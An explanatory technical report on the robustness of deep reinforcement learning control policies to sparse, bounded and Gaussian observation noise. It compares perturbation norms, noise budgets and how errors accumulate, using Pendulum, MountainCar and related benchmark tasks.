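# Robustness of deep reinforcement learning policies to sparse, bounded and Gaussian observation noise

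## Policies, observations and the benchmark tasks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions collect the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network takes sensor readings as input and outputs an action. Researchers have used the method to play Atari games and Go and to control robots and cars. The network's only information about the world comes from its readings, which contain errors. A worn sensor drifts, a GPS receiver misplaces a car by a few metres, and an intruder with access to the data stream could alter it deliberately. Robustness to observation noise is how well the network continues to collect reward despite such errors. Most research on it uses a small set of standard control tasks in simulation, because the experimenter then knows the true situation exactly and can add an error of any size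 to the network's input.

### The control loop

Pendulum, one of the simplest of these tasks, belongs to Gymnasium, an open-source collection of simulated environments. A rigid rod hangs from a pivot, and a motor has to swing it upright and keep it there. Every Gymnasium task follows the cycle shown in the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide. The program picks an action based on the latest observation, the simulator advances one step and returns a reward and a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends.

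The *state* is what the simulator needs to compute the next step. In Pendulum, it consists of the rod's angle θ, which is zero when the rod is upright, and its angular velocity. The *observation* is what the network receives: the cosine and sine of the angle, and the angular velocity. The *action* is a torque. The *policy*, usually written π, maps an observation to an action or to a probability for each possible action. When the sensors are accurate, Pendulum's three readings determine the state, and much of the literature uses "state" for both. When the readings contain errors, the observation no longer gives the true state. Independent errors in the cosine and sine can even produce a pair of values that doesn't correspond to any angle, so the observation matches no state.

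The remaining terms concern reward. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field, define the *return* of an episode as the discounted sum of its rewards,

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t and the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.98 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 13% of its face value; at γ = 0.9999 it counts for 99%. Discounting matters mostly in training. When researchers test a finished policy they normally add up the raw rewards, and "return" in what follows has that undiscounted meaning: nominal return when the observations are correct, perturbed return when they contain errors.

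The *value function* $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state s when the policy π chooses every action. The *Q-function* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from s when the first action is a and π chooses every action after that. If a rod leans slightly to one side, a torque that pushes it back toward upright has a higher Q-value than one that pushes it over.

Four training algorithms recur in the experiments:

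- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the Q-value of each available action, and its policy takes the action with the highest estimate.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a Q-function together with a policy network, which learns to output the single action that the Q-function rates highest.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) does something similar with a policy that draws its actions at random from a distribution, and adds a bonus for keeping that distribution wide.
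- PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a random policy and a value function on freshly collected episodes, and limits how far each update can move the policy.

DQN has to compare actions one by one, so it needs a short list of them. DDPG and SAC output continuous actions, such as a torque of 1.37, and PPO can output discrete or continuous actions. In Stable-Baselines3, a common library of ready-made implementations, DQN accepts only discrete actions and SAC accepts only continuous ones.

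### The tasks, and what failure looks like in each

| Task | Readings and their ranges | Action | Reward per step | End of episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | cos θ and sin θ (−1 to 1), angular velocity (−8 to 8 rad/s) | Torque u, −2 to 2 N m | −(θ² + 0.1 × angular velocity² + 0.001 × u²) | 200 steps |
| MountainCar, discrete | Position (−1.2 to 0.6), velocity (−0.07 to 0.07) | Push left, coast, push right | −1 | Position 0.5, or 200 steps |
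| MountainCar, continuous | The same two | Force, −1 to 1 | −0.1 × force², plus 100 on arrival | Position 0.45, or 999 steps |
| CartPole | Cart position (−4.8 to 4.8), pole angle (−24° to 24°), the velocity of each (no limit) | Push left, push right | +1 | Tilt over 12°, cart over 2.4 from the centre, or 500 steps |

Pendulum's motor is too weak to lift the rod directly. Moens, in *Pendulum*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, writes the motion as

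$$\dot\theta_{t+1}=\dot\theta_t+\left(\frac{3g}{2L}\sin\theta_t+\frac{3}{mL^2}\,u_t\right)\Delta t .$$

With gravity g = 10, a rod of length L = 1 and mass m = 1, and a time step of 0.05 seconds, gravity can change the rod's angular velocity by up to 0.75 rad/s in one step, and the motor can change it by at most 0.3 rad/s. The motor therefore cannot hold the rod still when it leans more than about 24 degrees from upright. If the rod passes that angle without enough speed to carry it back, it falls, and the policy has to swing it up again.

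According to the Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* page, the reward for a step lies between −16.27 and zero. A rod that hangs motionless receives −π², or −9.87, per step, about −1,974 over an episode. Even an excellent policy scores below zero, because each episode starts at a random angle and the swing-up takes time. Stable-Baselines3's *SAC Agent playing Pendulum-v1* averages −176, with a standard deviation of 102. The software project SLM Lab sets its pass mark at −200 in its *Discrete Benchmark*. Episodes don't end early when the rod falls, so failure in Pendulum is a matter of degree. A wobble lowers the return by a few points, and one fall with a recovery probably lowers it by about as much as the original swing-up. If the rod never gets up, the return is typically −1,000 or worse.

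MountainCar puts an underpowered car in a valley with a flag on the right-hand hill. In the discrete version, according to the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page, the engine changes the velocity by 0.001 per step and gravity by up to 0.0025, so the car has to roll back and forth to build up speed. It can reach the flag by always pushing in the direction it is already moving. A policy therefore needs little more than the sign of the velocity reading, which never exceeds 0.07 in magnitude.

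In MountainCar-v0, each step gives a reward of −1 and an episode ends after at most 200 steps. Every failed episode therefore returns exactly −200, whether the car stopped just short of the flag or never left the valley floor. Stable-Baselines3's *DQN Agent playing MountainCar-v0* averages −103, less than 100 points above a policy that always fails. A mean perturbed return of −150 could come from a car that reaches the flag slowly in every episode, or from one that reaches it at its usual speed in half of them and fails in the rest. Reporting the success rate with the mean distinguishes these cases.

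In the continuous version, under the rules on the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* page, the penalty for effort is at most 0.1 per step, or 99.9 over a full episode, and reaching the flag earns 100. An episode's return is thus positive if the car arrived and zero or negative if it did not. Stable-Baselines3's *SAC Agent playing MountainCarContinuous-v0* averages 94.5. *PPO Agent playing MountainCarContinuous-v0*, published by the developer araffin on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a policy with a mean return of −1.16 and a standard deviation of 0.05. This car never reaches the flag. It has learned to do almost nothing, with a typical force of about a tenth of the maximum. A car that uses full force and fails scores close to −100. Measuring the damage from an observation error by lost return alone would therefore place these two failures about 100 points apart, although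 neither car arrived.

Returns are easier to interpret in CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole. Each step earns one point, according to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, so the return counts the steps before the pole tips or the cart goes out of bounds. HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d are legged robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo that earn reward mainly for moving forward. Their policies receive 17, 11 and 17 readings and output 6, 3 and 6 joint torques, respectively. In the early-2026 runs of SLM Lab's *Continuous Benchmark*, PPO reached 6,241, 1,654 and 4,379 on the three tasks, and SAC reached 9,815, 1,417 and 3,124. A fall ends Hopper's episode, which otherwise lasts 1,000 steps, according to the Farama Foundation, so a single early mistake can lose most of the return. SLM Lab expects scores to be 10 to 30% lower in the current versions of these tasks than in the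 previous ones, so comparing returns across papers requires caution.

### Observation errors and other disturbances

Suppose Pendulum's rod is at rest, leaning 0.1 radians (about six degrees). The correct observation is (0.995, 0.100, 0), and a sensible policy might apply a torque of −1, which starts the rod moving back. If the sign of the second reading is reversed, the policy receives the observation for a rod leaning the other way, applies +1, and pushes the real rod further over. The reward for that step does not change, because the simulator computes it from the true angle and velocity and from the square of the torque. Later rewards are lower because the rod leans further and the policy needs time and torque to bring it back.

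This is an observation perturbation in the strict sense. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) model it formally as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in which the policy acts on a false state while the environment's next state depends on the true one. They distinguish it from several related problems also called robust reinforcement learning.

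Observation errors differ from changes in the dynamics. If the rod weighs 1.2 instead of 1, the policy receives the correct angle, but the same torque has a different effect. Engineers meet this problem when they train a policy in a simulator and then run it on a real machine. Observation errors also differ from changes in the action, as when the policy outputs a torque of 1 and a faulty motor delivers 0.7. An observation error also leads to a wrong action, but only one that the policy would choose for some permitted reading. Someone who controls the motor is not limited to those actions, so a policy that gives nearly the same action for all nearby readings is protected against observation errors but hardly at all against interference with the motor. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish observation errors from games against an opponent, whose moves change the true state for both players.

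An attacker who falsifies readings while the policy is still learning can spoil the policy itself, which then performs badly even with perfect sensors. Schott and colleagues call this poisoning, and reserve "evasion" for false inputs to a policy that has finished learning. This report is about evasion. Training on false readings also appears later as a defence, where the designer adds errors on purpose so that the policy learns to cope with them.

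### From image classifiers to game-playing policies

The question came from computer vision, where Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that imperceptibly small changes to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers called such pictures adversarial examples. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a quick way to make them, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction most increases the network's error.

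Policies that play video games also take images as input, and Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the method to them in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They trained policies for four Atari games with DQN and two other algorithms, then altered every frame the trained policies received. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more in many cases. The drop tended to be largest for DQN policies. Perturbations computed on a separately trained policy, without access to the target policy's network, also lowered scores, but by less. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so it disappears when the frame is stored in that format. An attacker would therefore have to change the pixel values inside the software rather than the picture on the screen.

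Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, had been working independently on the same problem, with one game (Pong) and one algorithm. They tested whether the direction of a perturbation mattered or only its size. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did little harm and noise of up to 0.05 did a lot, whereas FGSM succeeded at 0.001. Their noise was uniform between zero and its maximum, so it also brightened every frame slightly. The result therefore does not transfer directly to zero-mean Gaussian noise, but the gap between random noise and FGSM is wide enough that direction clearly matters.

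They also found that the timing of perturbations matters, which is not a factor when classifying single images. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 times in an episode, had little effect. About 120 perturbations did far more damage when they perturbed only frames in which the policy's value function was high, meaning that a point was near.

*Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) reports Behzadan and Munir's finding that adversarial examples could steer a trained policy's actions and, if the attacker kept using them during training, disrupt learning.

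These first results all concern images, which are easy to attack because they have so many inputs. If a network's output were a weighted sum of its inputs, shifting each input by ε in the worst direction would move the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of inputs. The policies that Huang and colleagues attacked took in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Pendulum has three readings and MountainCar two, so an error of 0.001 that halves a score on Atari may well have no effect on either task.

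## What L0, L2, L-infinity and Gaussian noise each allow

A policy that takes d readings receives o + δ instead of the correct observation o, where δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d) holds one error per reading. A noise model specifies which δ can occur. L0, L2 and L-infinity limits each define a set of permitted errors, from which an attacker may choose the most harmful. Under Gaussian noise, any error can occur, but large ones are rare and no attacker chooses the error.

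### Definitions and physical counterparts

| Noise model | Rule | Physical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | At most k readings change: $\lVert\delta\rVert_0=\#\{i:\delta_i\neq 0\}\le k$ | One broken or spoofed sensor |
| L2 | The Euclidean length has a limit: $\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le\varepsilon$ | A limited total error |
| L-infinity | Every reading has the same limit: $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_i\lvert\delta_i\rvert\le\varepsilon$ | A tolerance on every sensor |
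| Gaussian | Independent errors with mean zero: $\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$ | Thermal noise in the electronics |

An L-infinity limit bounds the error in each measurement separately, as a sensor's data sheet does. If a manufacturer guarantees each of three sensors to within ±0.1, the error lies in a cube with sides of 0.2, and all three sensors can be at their limits at once. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) chose this norm in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* for a robot that avoids pedestrians, because the true position could be anywhere in a box around the measured one.

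An L2 limit caps the total squared error across all readings, so a large error in one leaves less room for error in the others. This fits a positioning system whose estimate lies within a metre of the truth in any direction. It also fits an attacker who has to stay below the threshold of a fault detector that adds up squared discrepancies. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets an L2 limit at each step to keep the changes imperceptible. That makes sense for images, but people don't look at streams of joint velocities, so the detector is a better justification there.

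L0 counts the corrupted readings, regardless of how much each one changes. An L0 limit alone would therefore allow an unlimited error in one reading, so experimenters also restrict readings to the sensor's range or limit how much each one can change.

Gaussian noise sets no limit on the error in any reading. About one draw in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from zero, and a Pendulum episode has 600 draws (three readings at each of 200 steps), so an episode typically contains one or two such errors. The usual model keeps the standard deviation σ constant. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) also tests a σ that grows as the state moves away from its normal region, on the grounds that many real sensors become less accurate at high speeds and in extreme positions.

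### A linear policy for Pendulum

When Pendulum's rod is near upright, a simple formula can replace the neural network:

$$u = 1-(1\cdot\cos\theta+8\sin\theta+2\,\dot\theta).$$

This torque brings a slightly leaning rod back to upright without overshooting. The weights on the three readings are w = (1, 8, 2), so a perturbation δ changes the torque by −(δ₁ + 8δ₂ + 2δ₃), as long as the result stays within the motor's limits of ±2. The largest possible change for an error of size 0.1 depends on the norm used to measure the error.

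Under L-infinity noise, each reading can change the torque by up to 0.1 times its weight, and all of them can do so at once. The largest total change is 0.1 × (1 + 8 + 2) = 1.1, which is more than half of the motor's full torque.

Under L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum to the length of δ times the length of w, which is 0.1 × √(1 + 64 + 4) = 0.83. The sum reaches this limit when δ points in the same direction as w, at about (0.012, 0.096, 0.024), with nearly all of the error on the sine.

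With one corrupted reading and a cap of 0.1, the attacker chooses the reading with the largest weight and gets 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. With two, the attacker gets 1.0. With k corrupted readings, the attacker gets the cap times the sum of the k largest weights.

The L-infinity and L2 results are both instances of one rule,

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon} w^{\top}\delta=\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 ,$$

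where the q-norm is called the *dual* of the p-norm. The dual of L-infinity is L1, the sum of absolute values, and L2 is its own dual. The dual of L1 is L-infinity, which picks out the largest weight, so an L1 budget of 0.1 also gives 0.8. L0 is not a true norm, because doubling an error does not double the number of readings it touches, and the rule does not cover it. Lütjens and colleagues apply the rule to neural networks by first bounding the network from below with a linear function. For a small enough error, any smooth network behaves like a linear one whose weights are the slopes of its output at the current observation.

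Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 in each reading produces a Gaussian torque change, because a weighted sum of independent normal errors is normal. The change has mean zero, so it is as likely to help as to harm, and its standard deviation is 0.1 × √69, or 0.83. This typical size equals the largest change possible under L2. On almost one step in five, the Gaussian error changes the torque by more than 1.1, the maximum under L-infinity.

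The gap between random and aimed errors within a single step therefore depends on the number of readings, d. When ε equals σ, the largest output change under L-infinity noise, divided by the standard deviation of the change under Gaussian noise, is the L1 norm of the weights divided by their L2 norm. This ratio lies between 1 and √d. It is 1.3 for the linear policy and can't exceed about 1.7 for any policy with three readings, but it can reach 168 for an Atari policy with 28,224 inputs. This probably explains much of Kos and Song's finding that random noise had to be far larger than an aimed perturbation to do similar harm in Pong.

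HalfCheetah, with 17 readings, lies in between. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, added errors of up to 0.15 to each reading a PPO policy received. Errors drawn uniformly from this range lowered the policy's discounted return of 421.5 by 53, while their strongest attack lowered it by 321. The single-step ratio cannot explain the whole gap, because an attacker can also keep pushing in a harmful direction for many steps.

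The linear policy also shows how much the cap matters under L0. When the rod is upright and at rest, the correct observation is (1, 0, 0). With a cap of 0.1, corrupting the sine does the most damage. If the cap is instead the range of each reading, the velocity can jump from 0 to 8 and change the formula's output by 16, twice as much as the sine can. Even the cosine can change it by 2, by moving from 1 to −1, so any single broken sensor is enough to produce full torque.

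### Why equal epsilons are not equal threats

For every error in d readings,

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\sqrt d\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty ,$$

and if at most k readings change, √k can replace √d. Geometrically, the L2 ball of radius ε touches each face of the L-infinity cube from inside, and the cube's corners stick out to a distance of ε√d. In three dimensions the ball fills 52% of the cube. In 17 dimensions it fills about a millionth. L0 with one reading and a cap of ε permits only the line segments along the axes, which lie inside the ball.

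An L-infinity budget of 0.15 on HalfCheetah's 17 readings permits an error with a Euclidean length of up to 0.15 × √17 = 0.62, about four times what an L2 budget of 0.15 permits. The same L-infinity budget permits longer errors on tasks with more readings. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) used 0.15 for HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant with 111 readings and the Humanoid with 376, which permits errors of up to 0.62, 1.58 and 2.91 respectively.

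In the first comparison of norms on trained policies, Huang and colleagues attacked Atari policies under L-infinity, L2 and L1. They set the limit for each norm to the size of a perturbation that changes every input by ε, which is ε under L-infinity, ε√d under L2 and εd under L1, where d is the number of inputs. At ε = 0.001, the L1 limit is 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 inputs from black to white, since only the range of pixel values capped the change to each input. At equal ε, the L1 attacks caused the largest drops in performance by changing a few pixels a lot. In one Pong example, the best perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one.

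This ranking follows partly from how Huang and colleagues matched the limits. Every perturbation with an L-infinity norm of at most ε also satisfies their L2 limit, and every perturbation that satisfies the L2 limit also satisfies their L1 limit, so the L1 attacker could choose any perturbation open to the other two and many more. If all three norms had the same numerical limit, the nesting would be reversed. For the linear Pendulum policy, a limit of 0.1 in every norm gives torque changes of 1.1 under L-infinity, 0.83 under L2 and 0.8 under L1, while Huang and colleagues' matching gives 1.1, 1.44 and 2.4. A claim that one norm is more dangerous than another therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how the limits were matched.

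The same caution applies to *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin), which matched budgets in the same way on Space Invaders. The paper computed one fixed perturbation and added it to every frame. Under L2, it reduced one of the two kinds of policy to the level of random play at ε = 1, while under L-infinity it was ineffective. On a frame of 84 by 84 pixels, an L2 limit of ε = 1 allows a perturbation with a norm of 84 grey levels, which could be concentrated in a few pixels, whereas the L-infinity limit allows each pixel to change by at most one grey level.

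There are several possible rules for matching noise sizes across the different types, and some are already in use. The table starts from an L-infinity budget of 0.1 on Pendulum and shows the equivalent sizes for the linear policy.

| Matching rule | L2 budget | Cap on one reading | Gaussian σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Same Euclidean length (0.17) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.10, by root-mean-square length |
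| Same torque change (1.1) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13, for one standard deviation |
| Sensor tolerance taken as three standard deviations | not applicable | not applicable | 0.03 |

Matching by Euclidean length is simple and does not depend on the policy, but it favours concentrated errors, as the Atari results show. The length of Gaussian noise varies from step to step, so only an average can match the limit. The root-mean-square length is σ√d, and the expected length is slightly less. Many draws still exceed the limit.

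Matching noise by how much it changes the action compares the effects that reach the motor, but it makes the noise budget depend on the policy. A policy that reacts half as strongly to its readings would receive twice the budget, which cancels the advantage that a robustness test should reveal. The rule is therefore useful for comparing kinds of noise on one policy, but misleading for comparing different policies.

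Sensor specifications avoid this problem because they come from the machine. They are the only basis in the table for claims about a particular robot, such as whether it will keep walking with its gyroscope. Converting a tolerance to σ still depends on a convention, and taking the tolerance as two standard deviations instead of three would raise σ from 0.03 to 0.05.

Chen and colleagues propose a further option, which is to match by lost return. The user sets a tolerable loss β in discounted return, and their method computes a limit for each reading at each state,

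$$r_i(s)=\frac{\kappa-\lvert g_i(s)\rvert}{M_{ii}(s)} .$$

Here g measures how strongly a small error in reading i changes the expected quality of the policy's action, M is an upper estimate of the additional effect of larger errors, and κ is a constant that rises with β. The limit is large for readings that matter little at that moment. On HalfCheetah, four differently trained policies lost between 10 and 321 points under the strongest attack with a fixed L-infinity budget of 0.15. With β = 20, they lost between 4 and 20 points. The loss stayed within the tolerance in 77% of all 48 tests, but one Walker2d policy lost 60 points at β = 20. The formula is an approximation, and a stronger attack than the four tested could cause larger losses.

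When the acceptable loss in return is fixed, the measure of robustness is the largest observation error the policy can tolerate. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) takes this approach for tasks in which the policy never sees the full state. It seeks the largest deviation in the sensor model that keeps the worst-case loss below a threshold. An engineer can compare that deviation directly with a sensor's data sheet.

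### Units, scaling and impossible readings

All three norms treat a change of 0.05 in one reading as equal to a change of 0.05 in any other. This makes little sense in MountainCar, where a raw error of 0.05 is 3% of the position's range but 36% of the velocity's, and can reverse the sign of the velocity reading at any speed below 0.05. An experiment with a raw L-infinity budget of 0.05 in effect tests the policy with a nearly useless velocity reading and a slightly inaccurate position.

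The obvious remedy is to scale each reading before applying the budget. If MountainCar's position and velocity are both scaled to run from −1 to 1, a budget of 0.05 allows an error of 0.045 in position and 0.0035 in velocity. The engine needs three to four steps to change the velocity by that much, so the velocity error is small but not negligible.

Some readings, such as CartPole's two velocities, have no fixed range. Many training programs instead subtract each reading's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both measured during training. A budget of 0.1 then means a tenth of a standard deviation. These statistics, however, depend on which states the policy visited. If one Pendulum policy spent more of its training swinging wildly than another, its velocity readings have a larger standard deviation, so the same normalised budget exposes it to a larger physical error.

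Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, apply their L-infinity limit to the raw readings, before any normalisation inside the policy, so they need different budgets for different environments: 0.05 to 0.20 for three simulated car and drone tasks, 0.01 to 0.05 for a drone that flies in circles, and 0.003 to 0.007 for the driving simulator MetaDrive. MetaDrive's readings have a different scale, so its smaller budgets do not mean that the driving policy is the most fragile.

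A separate budget for each reading solves the problem more directly. Lütjens and colleagues replace the single ε with a list (ε₁, …, ε_d), and the dual-norm rule still works if each weight is multiplied by its budget. They set the budget to zero for everything except position. For the linear Pendulum policy, budgets of 0.02 on the cosine and sine and 0.2 on the velocity give a largest torque change of 0.02 × 1 + 0.02 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.58. Most of this change comes from the velocity, whereas most of it came from the sine when the budgets were equal.

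The scale of Gaussian noise can also differ between readings. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) describes a drone policy whose observation noise has a σ of 0.001 for position error and velocity, and 0.002 for attitude and angular velocity. The policy also observes its own previous action, which receives no noise because the computer has an exact record of its last command.

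Chen and colleagues measured how much the harm from an offset depends on which reading it corrupts. They took a PPO policy for Hopper with a nominal return of 3,548 and added a constant offset to one of its 11 readings at a time. An offset of 0.4 in the torso's angle caused no loss (the return was 3,584), but the same offset in the torso's angular velocity reduced the return to 415. A noise budget that has little effect when spent on one reading can therefore ruin the return when spent on another. The ranking of readings by harm also changed with the size of the offset. At 0.2 and 0.3, corrupting the torso's height did the most harm, with returns of 2,169 and 1,501. The tests used only positive offsets, and returns were averaged over 20 episodes. Small differences therefore mean little, but the fall to 415 is far outside that uncertainty.

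Scaling each reading separately does not account for the relations between readings. For example, the squares of Pendulum's cosine and sine always add up to 1. If the rod is upright and an L-infinity error of 0.1 turns (1, 0) into (1.1, 0.1), the squares add up to 1.22 and no angle matches. The policy never encountered such a pair in training, and may respond to it worse than to any error a real sensor could produce. A simple check on the sum of squares would also detect the attack. Chen and colleagues' definition avoids this problem in principle by requiring the perturbed observation to be a possible state, but a plain box around the three readings includes impossible ones.

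On a real pendulum, a single encoder would normally measure the angle, and software would compute the cosine and sine from it. An encoder error of 0.1 radians at upright changes the pair to (0.995, 0.100) and shifts the linear policy's torque by about 0.8. Because the one faulty sensor changes both readings, an L0 limit of one reading excludes this error. The physically sensible way to perturb Pendulum is to add the error to the angle and then recompute both readings.

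### Budgets over time

An episode consists of many observations, and a budget needs to specify how they share it. Under a per-step budget, the limit applies afresh to every δₜ. Under a per-episode budget, it applies to the whole sequence:

$$\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\delta_t\rVert_p^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le B .$$

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) uses this rule with p = 2. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) uses it with any finite p ≥ 1. For p = ∞, the sum would become a maximum and the two kinds of budget would be the same.

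An L2 error of 0.05 at each of Pendulum's 200 steps has an episode norm of 0.05 × √200 = 0.71. An attacker with that per-episode budget could instead put 0.16 into each of 20 steps, or all 0.71 into one. Kumar and colleagues allow this because some moments matter more than others. In Pong, for example, a wrong move does little harm while the ball is far away. Concentrating the error helps the attacker less in Pendulum. An error of 0.71 in one step would change the linear policy's output by 5.9, but the motor's torque cannot exceed 2, and the next correct reading arrives a twentieth of a second later. An error of 0.05 at every step changes the torque by up to 0.42 throughout the episode.

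The per-step allowance also depends on episode length. The same total of 0.71 allows 0.05 per step over 200 steps but only 0.022 over the 999 steps of continuous MountainCar, so numbers from per-step and per-episode studies cannot be compared without this conversion.

A limit on perturbation size is ambiguous when a policy receives several recent frames at once, because each frame reaches the policy several times. Hussenot and colleagues point out that if the attacker perturbs a frame anew each time, the total change to it can exceed the stated limit. They perturb each frame once, on arrival, and keep the error in place afterwards, as do Kumar and colleagues.

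Some threat models limit the number of attacked steps, which amounts to an L0 limit over time. The simplest version perturbs every n-th observation. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for policies that plan with a learned model of the environment, includes such tests to represent attackers with little computing power or bandwidth. These policies carry information from one step to the next, so an occasional error can persist in their memory. Other attacks choose which steps to perturb. Kos and Song attacked in Pong when the value function was high, while Xiong and colleagues attacked when it was low, because a low value can mean that a walking robot is about to fall. A description of the threat model should therefore include both the number of attacked steps and the rule for choosing them.

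Errors at successive steps can also be related. Gaussian noise in its standard form is independent from step to step, while a miscalibrated or drifting sensor errs in the same direction for a long time. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add a second limit to the per-step one,

$$\lVert\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\rVert\le\bar\varepsilon ,$$

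and usually set it to a fifth of ε. Two errors of size ε can differ by at most 2ε, so a limit above 2ε has no effect.

Liang and colleagues argue that a steady push in one direction is harder to balance against than pushes that alternate. The linear Pendulum policy behaves this way. Adding 0.1 to all three readings at every step lowers the torque by 1.1, and the rod settles about 20 degrees from upright, close to the angle at which the motor can no longer hold it. If the error changes sign at every step, the rod trembles by a fraction of a degree. The two error sequences have the same size under every norm, both per step and per episode.

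In their experiments, the time-coupled attacker did more damage to one robustly trained policy when the second limit was tight than when it was loose. Tightening the limit cannot increase the maximum possible damage, since the looser attacker could have chosen the same errors. The tighter attacker did better because training finds a good strategy more easily among fewer options, and attackers without the restriction had missed that strategy. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lets the permitted change grow at each step by a fraction of the previous error's size. If that fraction is a tenth and the errors stay at full size, a limit that starts at ε/5 reaches 2ε after 18 steps and no longer restricts the attacker.

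At the extreme, the error never changes. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* calls such a model "sticky" because the adversary cannot change the perturbation after choosing it. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), a fixed, precomputed perturbation lowered the return on Walker2d more than a gradient attack recomputed at each step, once ε reached 0.12. On Humanoid, the gradient attack was stronger.

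### One reading out of two, or out of thousands

Most evidence on sparse errors comes from images, where one corrupted input is a tiny part of the observation. One input is half of the observation in MountainCar and a third in Pendulum. Huang and colleagues' L1 attack at ε = 0.001 could completely change about 0.1% of an image's inputs, which would be less than one input in either of these tasks.

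Some of the image results also apply to sensor readings. A network that tolerates a small change to every input can still fail when a few inputs change a lot, so a policy that passes an L-infinity test needs a separate test for broken sensors. A spoofed speedometer is also much like the fake ball in Pong, because both give the policy a plausible picture of a different situation.

The amount of damage measured on images does not carry over to MountainCar, because images are highly redundant. If one pixel fails, its neighbours show nearly the same thing, and a filter can often repair it. In MountainCar, the car's position does not indicate which way it is moving, so a policy that acts on one observation at a time cannot recover a lost velocity reading.

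Which reading is corrupted also matters more than how many are. A policy that always pushes in the direction of motion ignores position, so a false position reading has no effect on it. A velocity reading with the wrong sign makes the car brake whenever it moves, so it never builds up enough speed to reach the flag. Both corruptions have an L0 norm of 1. A trained network probably uses both readings, and its losses could fall anywhere between these extremes. With only two readings, an experimenter can corrupt each in turn over its whole range and measure the losses directly instead of estimating them from Atari.

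## How a wrong observation becomes lost return

A wrong observation lowers later rewards because it leads to a wrong action, which changes the true state, as with Pendulum's leaning rod. How much return is lost depends on whether later errors add to the damage and whether the policy can recover in that environment.

### One error through the loop

A system with a single number as its state is enough to show how errors accumulate. The policy tries to keep x at zero:

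$$x_{t+1}=1.05\,x_t+u_t,\qquad u_t=-0.15\,(x_t+e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the observation error. Without control, any deviation grows by 5% per step, much as a leaning rod falls further. With correct readings, the policy turns this growth into decay, and each step leaves 90% of the deviation.

Suppose x is 0 but the reading is 1 for a single step. The policy applies −0.15, which moves the state to −0.15. If all later readings are correct, the deviation shrinks to −0.135, then −0.122. More than half of it is gone after seven steps.

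A constant error e pushes the state by −0.15e at every step, before the earlier pushes have faded. The pushes all have the same sign, so they add up to −0.15e × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −1.5e. The reading is then −0.5e, and the policy's response exactly cancels the 5% growth, so the state stays there for as long as the error lasts. If the state starts at zero, no other sequence of errors between −e and e can push it further.

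Independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation e largely cancel. Their variances add, giving the state a variance of 0.15²e² × (1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …) = 0.118e² and a standard deviation of only 0.34e. If the reward is −x², the constant error lowers it by 2.25e² per step, while the Gaussian noise lowers it by 0.118e² on average, about 19 times less. An error that alternates between e and −e lowers it by only 0.006e².

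If each step leaves a fraction a of the deviation, the constant error shifts the state by √((1 + a)/(1 − a)) times the state's standard deviation under Gaussian noise. This factor is 4.4 at a = 0.9 and 14 at a = 0.99, so a system that recovers slowly is especially vulnerable to persistent errors. An attacker can produce the constant error without planning ahead, by always pushing x away from zero.

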